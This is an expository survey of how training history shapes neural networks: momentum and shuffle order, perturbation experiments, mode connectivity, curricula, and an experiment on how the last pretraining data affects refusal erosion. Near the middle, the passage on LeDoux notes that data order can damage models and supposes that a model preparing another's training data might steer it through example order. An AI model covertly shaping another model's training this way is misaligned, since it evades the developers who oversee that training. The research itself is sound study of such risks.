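Most large models are trained not with plain SGD but with optimisers that keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that momentum makes the order of the data matter more. By the end of a stretch of training, an early gradient has acted through the average for more steps than a late one, so its position affects how much it has moved the weights. Suppose the average keeps 90% of its old value at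 each step and takes 10% from the new gradient. After two steps, the first gradient has had a total weight of 0.19 and the second 0.10. These totals multiply η, so the effect of order is roughly proportional to η, whereas under plain SGD it was proportional to η². In the example with A and B, starting from an empty average, the gap becomes about +0.044. Halving the step size roughly halves this gap, to 0.022, but cuts the plain SGD gap to a quarter, from −0.08 to −0.02.

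Sweeney checked the prediction by replaying the same batches in different orders from one saved state. The variance between orders grew as the step size to the power 4.00 for SGD, 2.00 with momentum and 1.83 with AdamW, the optimiser that most language models use. The predicted powers are 4, 2 and 2, because variance scales as the square of the gap. The result covers a short window of steps, and reshuffling can average the effect out over a long run. Still, the effect was large enough to make a comparison of two data mixtures for fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, unreliable. One mixture was half mathematics and half computer code, the other was 70% mathematics and 30% code, and each had 25 shuffles. Comparing one shuffle of each mixture reversed the average result 16.5% of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7% of the time at the highest. The average differences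 in loss were only about 0.001.

Momentum also means that a run's state includes more than its weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys what else a run carries forward, including the optimiser's averages, the position in the shuffled data and the running statistics that some network layers keep. If an average keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, a gradient's contribution to it halves in about seven steps. The gradient's effect on the weights can last longer, depending on the shape of the loss.

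### Why some losses forget a gap and others keep it

Suppose the two copies in the example, now at −0.34 and −0.26, continue training on the same batches in the same order. Each step on A multiplies the gap between them by 0.9, and each step on B multiplies it by 0.6. After ten more passes through both batches, the gap is below 0.0002.

If the first copy always trains on A before B and the second always trains on B before A, the gap between them never vanishes, because each pass creates a new one. The copies settle at about −0.74 and −0.57, on either side of −0.6, where the total loss is lowest. With a step size of 0.01, they settle at about −0.613 and −0.597, roughly eleven times closer together. As the step size goes to zero, both end at −0.6. Training usually finishes with small steps, so on a loss with a single minimum, the order has almost no effect on where the copies end up.

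The loss ¼(w² − 1)² instead has two valleys, with its lowest points at w = −1 and w = +1 and a ridge between them at 0. If an earlier difference in order has left one copy at −0.04 and the other at +0.04, the gap between them is 0.08, as before. Near the ridge the loss curves downward, so each step of size 0.1 pushes the copies further apart, at first by about 10% a step. After 60 steps, one is within 0.01 of −1 and the other is within 0.01 of +1. Smaller steps slow the copies down, but they still end in different valleys. If they had started at 0.02 and 0.10, with the same gap but on the same side of the ridge, both would have ended at +1.

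In general, a step multiplies a small gap by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature in the direction of the gap. The gap shrinks if h is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if h is negative, as on the ridge, or if h is above 2/η, because each step then overshoots and leaves a larger gap on the other side.

A linear classifier has no hidden layers, and its loss has no separate valleys. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in the starting weights of linear classifiers, training stayed almost the same throughout, and all the finished models gave identical answers on the test set. When they added one hidden layer, the finished models differed. The standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0 to 0.28 points with a fully connected layer and to 0.14 points with a convolutional layer, a type designed for images.

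### Perturbing one copy

A real network has too many weights for anyone to map its ridges, but researchers can find out when a run is near one by disturbing it and watching what happens. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small random change to the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end on the same batches with the same augmentation, on hardware set to be deterministic. Without the added change, the two copies came out identical, so any difference at the end came from the change.

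Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The researchers measured the size of each change relative to the size of the network's random starting weights, and tried two kinds. One moved the weights along the gradient of an extra batch, a direction that training might plausibly take. The other moved them in a random direction. They compared the finished copies in four ways:

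1. The straight-line distance between the two sets of weights.
2. The loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between them.
3. The barrier after reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, since networks that differ only in the order of their units compute the same function.
4. The dissimilarity of the signals inside the two networks, at the last block of layers, when both process the same images.

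At the start of training, a change of 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier. The same relative change to a single weight, which is well below the noise that GPUs introduce, also produced one. The direction of the change made little difference at this stage. Applying the same changes 0.5% of the way through training, after roughly 125 of 25,000 steps, produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only a 10% change produced any barrier. Kwok and colleagues call the early period chaotic. It ends quickly, as sensitivity dropped sharply while the recipe was still raising the learning rate, which took the first 2% of training.

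Reordering the units did not reduce the barriers. A better matching method might, but the researchers think this is unlikely because the method they used does reduce barriers somewhat between networks with unrelated starting weights. The fourth measure also suggests that the copies learned different functions. Their internal signals differed more when the change was earlier or larger, and averaging the predictions of more dissimilar copies gave better accuracy.

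Kwok and colleagues found that copies ended up about equally far apart whatever the size of the initial change, and that neither the distance between them nor the barrier grew exponentially. This differs from the simple rule for small gaps, under which the distance can grow exponentially and should be proportional to the initial change. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) did find exponential growth, lasting about 30 passes through the data, in small fully connected networks. No starting point led to such growth at learning rates below a certain range, while nearly all did above it. "Chaotic" therefore has a precise meaning in that paper, but in *The Butterfly Effect* it means, more loosely, that tiny changes reliably matter.

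Kwok and colleagues reduced the early sensitivity but could not remove it. A wider, shallower network was more stable, as was one whose learning rate rose more slowly. Combining the two helped further, but changes at the very start still produced barriers. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear. The paper's main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but an appendix reports the reverse for both.

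Pretrained networks were far more stable. When the researchers pretrained an image network on one set of photographs and fine-tuned it on another, changes of up to 1% produced almost no barrier, though the copies' weights still drifted apart. In one set of runs, the copies finished 39.4 units apart after a 0.001% change and 40.4 units apart after a 1% change, with zero barrier in both cases. A large distance between two runs' weights is therefore weak evidence that they reached different solutions.

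In language models, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. On two of five tasks, fine-tuning BERT was least stable from the most heavily pretrained starting point. The researchers also found that longer pretraining made OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suspect that the pretrained models had fitted their original data too closely. Starting all 100 BERT copies from the same fully pretrained weights therefore did not guarantee that they would reach the same solution.

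### Copying a run partway through

A single change tests how fragile a run is, but two ordinary training runs receive different batches throughout. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how long a run must train before those differences stop changing which solution it reaches. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own data order and augmentation. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two finished networks' weights, and counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. They repeated this for many values of k, with three sets of starting weights and three pairs of copies for each.

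With k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights. A very small network that reads handwritten digits was already stable, with error rising by less than a point along the line. For every larger network, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. As k increased, the rise got smaller and eventually almost disappeared:

| Network | Data | Copies end connected from | Share of training |
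|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

The small ResNet-20 became stable, meaning that the connected region it would reach was fixed, after 3% of training, and the much larger ResNet-50 after 20%. These figures are based on test error. Based on training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

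A copy made later has less time left to drift, which could by itself explain why late copies stay connected. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after step k, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the stability comes from the state the network has reached by step k.

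The threshold for ResNet-20 comes 3% of the way through training, later than the 0.5% at which Kwok and colleagues saw sensitivity fall sharply, but the two experiments test different things. Kwok and colleagues also ran the copy-and-continue procedure and found barriers at least as high as those from a single perturbation the size of one step's noise. This is expected, since the copies receive different batches at every step instead of once.

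Summers and Dinneen trained classifiers identically for some time and only then let a source of randomness vary. Waiting for 50 of the 500 passes through the data hardly reduced the spread in final accuracy, and longer delays reduced it only gradually. This is compatible with the finding that early training settles which connected region a run reaches. Two networks in the same region can still give different answers on individual images, because later randomness keeps changing which hard images each gets right. Independent disagreements of this kind are enough to produce a spread of the size Summers and Dinneen measured.

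These thresholds come from image classifiers and may be different for language model pretraining. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained 32 models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. For each seed, one run was unchanged, and the other three each had a single row of text changed in one batch. The change came at step 200 of 9,536, about 2% of the way through training, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. Until then, runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical.

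Fifty steps later, for all eight seeds, models that had trained on a readable inserted passage predicted it slightly better than models that had trained on a different one. Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage by the end of training. But by then the distance between the altered run and its unaltered copy was 44.1% of the distance between runs with different seeds, though the barrier between them was only 3.0% as high. The 44.1% is probably an underestimate, because two networks that compute nearly the same function can have very different weights, which exaggerates the distance between seeds.

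One unusual row of text at that stage therefore moved GPT-2 a long way, but not out of its region. The experiment changed the data only once, at step 200, so it does not show when language models settle. It did not test changes in the first steps, where Kwok and colleagues found image networks most sensitive, or runs that keep receiving different text for the remaining 98% of training.

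## What changes when the training examples come in a different order

Speck and Shepard changed one row of text in one batch. A new seed reshuffles every batch, but it usually also changes the starting weights and the dropout, so a difference between runs with different seeds may not come from order alone. To find out what order does, researchers have to keep everything else fixed or choose the order deliberately.

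### Six runs of one speech recogniser

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, held almost everything else constant. They adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a speech-to-text model, using 460 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, and compared six runs with different seeds. Every run started from the same released weights, identical to the last byte, so differences between the runs could not come from the starting weights.

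On LibriSpeech recordings that the model had not trained on, the six runs had word error rates (roughly the percentage of words that the model gets wrong) within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice. When the model had a decoder four times as large, runs with three different seeds were up to 0.06 points apart on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points apart on Common Voice.

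With the starting weights fixed, a seed can affect a run only through the data order and dropout. Ginjala and colleagues therefore retrained the model with four of the seeds and dropout turned off. They report how this changed the gaps between groups of speakers, but not how it changed the 8.57-point spread. Their main measure is the error rate of the worst-served ethnic group minus that of the best-served one, divided by the overall error rate. Without dropout, the standard deviation of this measure across seeds was still 78% of its value with dropout. For three other group measures, it was 92% to 96%.

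Most of the variation therefore occurs even without dropout. Ginjala and colleagues don't attribute this remaining variation to data order, because they did not force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed sequence. Their caution is justified, since Summers and Dinneen found that GPU rounding alone made image classifiers disagree about as often as shuffling did. If several sources can each produce nearly the whole spread, removing one changes little and doesn't show which source is responsible. Varying only the shuffle, on deterministic hardware, would be more informative. Rounding may matter less for this model than for those classifiers, because this model started from trained weights, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained image networks were much less sensitive to tiny changes.

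The standard deviation of the ethnicity gap was 1.20 times as large after three passes through the data, each in a new order, as after one pass, so longer training did not average the effect away. A larger and more varied training set reduced the effect. With 460 hours of training audio, changing the seed shifted the group measures more than a 2.7-fold change in how much the model compresses the audio in 23 of 30 comparisons. After the researchers added about 500 hours of other recordings, this was true in only 6 of 30.

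### Easy examples first

Random shuffling can show that runs differ, but researchers have to choose the order themselves to learn whether a particular order has a predictable effect. The best-known choice is a curriculum, which starts with easy examples and adds harder ones.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether ordering images by difficulty helps. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably networks classify it when it is left out of their training data. A schedule set how much of the data the network could use at each point in training, for example starting with the easiest 20% and reaching the full set 80% of the way through. They tried 180 schedules, each with easy images first, hard images first and a random order, and ran every combination with three seeds.

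Many of the schedules beat the average ordinary run, but with 540 combinations, some would do so by luck. For a fair comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained 540 ordinary networks, put them into 180 groups of three and took the best group's average. No schedule or order was significantly better than that baseline on either of two standard image datasets. The order made no visible difference, and on one dataset the best average came from random order.

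Training on easy examples first beat ordinary training in two situations. When training was cut from 35,200 steps to 1,760 (about five passes through the data) or 352 (about one), easy-first networks did better than ordinary ones, and hard-first networks did not. Easy-first training also won by a wide margin when the labels of 20% to 80% of the images were scrambled. At 20% and 60%, though, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images, so the gain came from leaving out bad data, not from the order of the good data. The result for short training is more relevant to language models, which typically see most of their text only once.

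Wu and colleagues also recorded the point after which each network always labelled a given image correctly, and counted the image as learned from then on. Under ordinary shuffling, similar networks learned images in a similar order. Showing the hard images first made networks learn them sooner, but the final accuracy was about the same. Hubinger's low path-dependence case would predict this kind of result, where the order of learning changes but the outcome doesn't.

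However, that result is only a score on ordinary test images, and the 100 BERT copies also had nearly equal scores on ordinary tests. The experiment doesn't show whether easy-first and hard-first networks would behave alike on unfamiliar images.

Looking only at the best result can also hide an effect of order. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model to design neural networks, presenting the training examples either in a planned sequence (a curriculum) or in random order. At three of five stages, random order's best score matched or beat the curriculum's, and the curriculum had a clear lead at only one. But scores under random order varied much more from one pass to the next, so stopping training at the wrong time would have produced a much worse model. After one pass, the model produced no working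 design in 15 attempts, which never happened with the curriculum.

Training on part of the data first can also do harm. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, compared networks trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it with networks trained on all of it from fresh random weights. Both reached a similar training loss, but the networks trained on part of the data first did worse on new data. This is consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues. They were looking for schedules that improve on ordinary training, so they compared the best ones, and a harmful schedule would not have shown up.

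The posterior formula allows for none of this, because the final training set is the same with or without the head start.

### A fixed order for modular addition

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports a much larger effect of order. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. LeDoux trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs and tested it on a million others. Four networks had the same starting weights, training pairs and settings, and differed only in the arrangement of the pairs.

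| Arrangement | Same in every pass? | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, then by the first number | Yes | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random shuffle | Yes | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random shuffle for each pass | No | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the correct answer | Yes | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

By the end of training, the network trained on a new shuffle of the data for each pass had memorised all its training pairs but got almost no new pairs right. Guessing would score 0.01%.

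LeDoux's explanation starts from the term in the previous section that makes the order of two updates matter, which arises because a step on batch A changes the gradient of batch B. When the order stays the same, these effects repeat in every pass and add up, whereas changing the order each pass makes them push in different directions and mostly cancel.

The order also affected how the network represented numbers. Networks that solve this task often represent each number by its position on a set of waves. In the network trained on sorted pairs, the strongest wave early in training repeated 101 times over the range of possible numbers. The sorting produced this wave, which has a period of 9,973/101, or about 98.7, so first numbers that are 99 apart sit at almost the same point on it. The same wave was strongest with all six seeds that LeDoux tried, although each seed also chose different training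 pairs. This is good evidence that history matters in the sense defined earlier, because someone who knew the order could have predicted the wave.

The evidence that a sequence of batches did this is weaker. Fixing the order of the pairs also fixes which 256 pairs share a batch. In the sorted data, each first number appears in about 30 pairs, so a batch covers only eight or nine first numbers, and in most batches they all sit near the same point on the 101-wave. The network could learn that wave from the contents of the batches, regardless of their sequence. LeDoux acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effect of the contents from the effect of the sequence. Keeping the batches the same and shuffling only their sequence in each pass would separate them.

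The comparison of 99.5% with 0.30% needs some qualification too. Training stopped when a network reached 99.5% on the test pairs, so that figure doesn't show a stable level of accuracy. In its last 100 passes, the network that trained on sorted pairs dropped as low as 92.7%. LeDoux also ran the reshuffled version with only one seed. An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the gap, since eleven of the twelve runs with a fixed order succeeded and the twelfth still reached 20% to 25%. The settings might explain it, because all four arrangements used the same learning rate and weight decay. In LeDoux's smaller experiments, reducing the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01 made reshuffled networks take seven times as long to learn the task. With other settings or more time, the reshuffled network might have learned this task too.

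Those smaller experiments used remainders after division by 97 and about a quarter of all possible pairs. With that much data, every arrangement succeeded. At the higher weight decay, the fixed orders took 230 passes and reshuffling took 253. At the lower weight decay, the single fixed shuffle took 1,206 and reshuffling took 1,776. The order determined whether the network learned the task at all only when data were scarce. LeDoux also thinks a fixed random shuffle works because, in modular arithmetic, almost any fixed sequence of numbers contains a regularity that helps with the task. The same may not hold for language or images.

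Two of the paper's broader claims are stronger than its measurements support. LeDoux attributes about 85% of each pass's gradient to order, but this figure is the share of the gradient that does not line up with the average of three reshuffled passes. That share includes random noise, and it was 87% for the network that failed with reshuffled data and 83% for the one that succeeded with sorted data. LeDoux also writes in the abstract that the training set is "well below established sample complexity lower bounds", but disclaims having broken any proven bound in the discussion. LeDoux has published the code and data, and estimates that others can check the main result on one GPU in under 36 hours.

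If the result holds, inspecting training examples for signs of tampering would not reveal what their order does, because every pair in the sorted data is correct and the sorted and shuffled sets contain the same examples. LeDoux cites Shumailov and colleagues, who damaged models by changing only the order of their data. LeDoux worries that no attacker is necessary, because a model that prepares another's training data, and whose reward depends on how well the other learns, may come to favour influential orders without anyone intending it. To prevent this, LeDoux proposes having a separate process shuffle the data.

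Developers train language models in stages, with different data in each, and they choose the order of the stages. A defender of the posterior hypothesis could argue that it covers only ordinary shuffled training, which would exclude the sorted data, but that would also exclude this staged training.

### What a model trained on last

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether the end of one training stage affects later stages. They started with a version of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved early in pretraining after it had read 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, about 1% of what the model had already read. The sources were general web text, web text chosen with a different filter, writing about values and how AI models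 should behave, mathematics, synthetic educational text, and safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them.

All six branches then went through the same two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained on 100,000 instructions paired with good responses, including some that taught them to refuse harmful requests. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they trained on 60,000 pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The preferences rewarded helpfulness, and this stage was not meant to change refusal.

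After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety branches looked alike, differing by about a point on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. On average over three sets of harmful requests, the web branch refused 89.5% and the safety branch 88.2%.

To measure what the next stage did, Lu and colleagues defined refusal erosion. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Then, for each branch,

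$$E = R_{\text{after supervised fine-tuning}} - R_{\text{after DPO}}$$

A branch can end with a higher refusal rate either by starting higher or by losing less, and erosion measures only the loss. It was 32.2 points for the web branch and 24.0 for the safety branch, which left them refusing about 57% and 64% of harmful requests. The safety branch finished about seven points ahead even though it had started slightly behind.

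The result also held when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They took the two branches from the end of supervised fine-tuning and trained them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

The branches compared so far differ in both the content of their training data and when they were trained on it. To isolate the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same two sets of 500 million tokens, one of safety text and one of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table gives the erosion under DPO for both comparisons.

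| Harmful requests from | Web text only | Safety text only | Web text, then safety text | Safety text, then web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |

With safety text last, the model kept more of its refusals on all three tests, by 10 to 19 points. With safety text first, it lost about as much as models trained on no safety text. Unlike the differences between random shuffles, this effect is consistent in direction, so a developer could use it on purpose. A posterior that depends only on which examples a model was trained on predicts no difference between the last two columns.

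Two models can behave the same and then respond differently to the same training. Consider a model with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by both. It returns its input unchanged when u = 1 and v = 1, and also when u = 2 and v = 0.5. Suppose we train both versions for one step to output 0 when the input is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for each weight is the value of the other weight, so the first model moves to u = 0.9 and v = 0.9, and the second to u = 1.95 and v = 0.3. Given an input of 1, the first now returns 0.81 and the second about 0.59, so the second model's output has fallen more than twice as far.

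A model's behaviour depends only on the function its weights compute, but the effect of further training also depends on how they compute it. The branches can diverge even without leftover momentum because their training history is already in the weights, where a developer's behavioural tests after supervised fine-tuning can't detect it. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers publish what a model trained on last along with its test scores.

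The researchers do not know how the safety text protects refusal. DPO changed the weights of the web and safety branches by almost the same amount, which rules out the explanation that it barely affected the safety branch. Copying refusals from the text is also an unlikely explanation, because the writing about values contained more explicit refusal phrases but gave no consistent protection. Oddly, the synthetic educational text did give some protection. After DPO, that branch's overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's.

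The safety branch keeps a general tendency to refuse. It also more often refused harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. The two branches' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a separate classifier.

The three seeds behind each figure vary fine-tuning, DPO and testing, but not the extra pretraining, so we can't tell how much two branches would differ if both were trained on the same last 500 million tokens in different orders. A repeat with Pythia-1B, a different model of similar size, makes chance a less likely explanation. The refusal rate fell 25.3 points from 84.3% in the web branch and 10.5 points from 79.6% in the safety branch, although these starting rates were further apart than in the first experiment.

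The effect was smaller when the model had already been trained on more tokens. Protection was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion, 3.0 points (with a standard deviation of 4.5) after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion, when the model's developers had essentially finished pretraining it. This comparison kept some test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. Lu and colleagues did not try a 1% window at 4 trillion, which would take about 40 billion tokens.

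## Whether separate runs end in the same solution

Lu and colleagues' web and safety branches had similar test scores after fine-tuning, but the next stage of training changed them by different amounts. Similar scores therefore don't show that two runs have reached the same solution. Researchers have compared solutions more directly by measuring the loss at points between two sets of weights and by analyzing how small networks calculate their answers.

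### The barrier between two networks

Take two trained networks of the same design, with weights θ_A and θ_B. Averaging them weight by weight gives a third network, and so does any other mixture, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other. All these mixtures lie on the straight line between θ_A and θ_B. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on that line exceeds the same mixture of the two networks' own losses:

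$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \big(\lambda L(\theta_A) + (1-\lambda) L(\theta_B)\big) \Big]$$

If the networks' own losses are 0.2 and 0.4, a loss of 0.3 at the halfway point is no barrier, but a loss of 1.3 there makes the barrier at least 1. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. ("Mode" here means a solution that training finds.)

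A barrier can appear even between two networks that compute the same function. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, w_2 x)$$

Network A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, with v₁ = v₂ = 1. Its first unit responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones, so it returns the absolute value of x. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, so it also returns the absolute value of x. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and −1, the target for both is 1, and the loss is the mean squared error. Both networks then have a loss of 0. Halfway between their weights, w₁ and w₂ are both 0, so the network returns 0 for every input and the loss is 1.

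### Curved paths

In 2018, two groups independently found curved paths of low loss between networks trained from different starting weights, even though the loss can be high on the straight line between them.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained each of several image classifiers ten times and searched for low-loss paths between the trained networks. Their method, borrowed from molecular physics, places a chain of points along the straight line between two networks, moves each point toward lower loss at right angles to the chain, and adds points wherever the loss is still high. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on a path averaged 0.032, compared with 0.016 at the ends and about 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 8.5% at the ends to at most 8.9% on the path. These rises were smaller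 in deeper and wider networks, and the researchers concluded that the solutions lie in one connected region rather than in separate valleys.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend can connect two separately trained networks while keeping loss low. They fixed the two ends and trained the position of the bend, repeatedly picking a random point on the path and adjusting the bend to lower the loss there. On the straight line between two copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, test error reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Along the bent paths, error stayed nearly constant. There are many such paths, and two searches between the same pair of networks, which were 50 units apart, put the bend in places 29.6 units apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface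 Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found low-loss regions of several dimensions that join many independent solutions.

Spare units make such detours possible. Without any, no path joins networks A and B without a rise in loss. To get from 1 to −1, w₁ must pass through 0, and at that moment only the second unit is working. That unit cannot respond to both positive and negative inputs, so the network returns 0 for one of the two training inputs and the loss is at least 0.5. With a third unit, which starts idle at v₃ = 0, the loss can stay at zero all the way:

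1. Set w₃ to −1, then lower v₂ to 0 while raising v₃ to 1. Unit 3 now does the work of unit 2.
2. Move w₂ from −1 to 1, which has no effect while v₂ is 0. Then lower v₁ to 0 while raising v₂ to 1.
3. Move w₁ from 1 to −1, then lower v₃ to 0 while raising v₁ to 1.

The network has changed from A to B while giving the right answer throughout. Draxler and colleagues make the same argument with a network that computes exclusive or (one or the other but not both). They suggest that modern networks have enough spare units to allow such changes everywhere.

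However, the networks they joined made different mistakes, so they were not copies of each other with the units reordered. Among the ResNets and a related design, the sets of test images that two networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. Predictions also change along a path. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network partway along, which only helps if the two make different mistakes. When the second network was at least 40% of the way along, this average was as accurate as averaging the predictions of the two end networks.

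### Reordering the hidden units

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with the weights into and out of them, leaves the function a network computes unchanged. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate in *Git Re-Basin* that ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 such arrangements. The seed alone determines which one a run reaches, so two runs would almost always have a loss barrier between them even if they had learned the same function.

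Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that one can reorder the units of most solutions that SGD finds so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. The loss landscape would then effectively have a single basin, repeated in an enormous number of permuted copies.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with three ways of reordering units. The first pairs units that respond alike to the training data. The second ignores the data and pairs units with similar weights, one layer at a time, which usually takes seconds or minutes. The third, which is much slower, adjusts the order to lower the loss halfway between the two networks. After reordering, two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 had no barrier between them, which no one had shown before. On ImageNet,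 reordering shrank the barrier but did not remove it. In simpler networks, reordering removed little of the barrier early in training and more as training went on.

The same researchers also built a network by hand with solutions that no reordering can connect. SGD does not find those solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture, but the example shows that connectivity depends on the training procedure as well as the network's design. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some networks the barrier can be arbitrarily large even after reordering. Rescaling the weights can raise the barrier. Suppose network C has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = −10, with v₁ = v₂ = 0.1. It computes the same function as A because the large and small weights cancel. Halfway between A and C, the weights are 5.5, −5.5 and 0.55, and the network returns 3.025 instead of 1, a loss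 of about 4.1. With 100 and 0.01 in place of 10 and 0.1, the loss is about 600, and swapping the units barely reduces it.

Even if reordering can remove the loss barrier between any two networks, the networks may not all share a single basin. If B and C are each reordered to fit A, there may still be a barrier between the reordered B and C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, in which the right order may depend on the pair, from a strong claim, in which each network has one order that fits all the others. Only the strong claim would justify talking of a single basin.

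It is also unclear how much of the success comes from reordering. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening the networks steadily improved the average of two, until it performed as well as the originals without any reordering. Reordering did not reduce the barriers in experiments by Kwok and colleagues, whose copies started from almost identical weights. Width may partly explain the difference, since the earlier successes came from wide networks.

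### Barriers between transformers

Transformers have more ways to change their weights without changing their function. Their layers pass information through a shared vector, and rotating it in every layer, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the output the same. So does swapping attention heads, the parts that decide which earlier words to draw on. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these changes to reduce barriers, in some cases to zero. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports connected solutions in many mixture-of-experts designs, which send each input to a few of their many sub-networks, once the sub-networks were matched up across runs.

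Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested larger models. They took pairs of published networks that had been trained separately and used gradient descent to find changes to both that lowered the loss along the line between them. These changes didn't alter either network's function, so they could lower the loss only between the networks. The table gives the barrier for an image model and two sizes of the language model Pythia.

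| How the researchers aligned the networks | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Matching similar weights | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned changes to one network (earlier method) | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learned changes to both networks | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Matching weights had worked for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 but did almost nothing to lower the barriers here, even with Li and Shen's extension to rotations and attention heads. Learned changes removed about 90% or more of each barrier. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, a barrier of 4.60 for Pythia-1B makes the typical probability of the correct next word about a hundred times lower, while a barrier of 0.23 makes it about 20% lower.

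The barrier was also low for Pythia-6.9B but much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training might explain the difference. The search may also have missed an alignment that would lower the barrier. The conjecture that reordering is enough therefore has little support in large transformers. A broader version, which allows every change that preserves the function, nearly holds for some of them.

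### Two clusters of BERT models

Most of these studies measure loss on data like the training data, so they don't show whether connected networks behave alike on other kinds of data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI.

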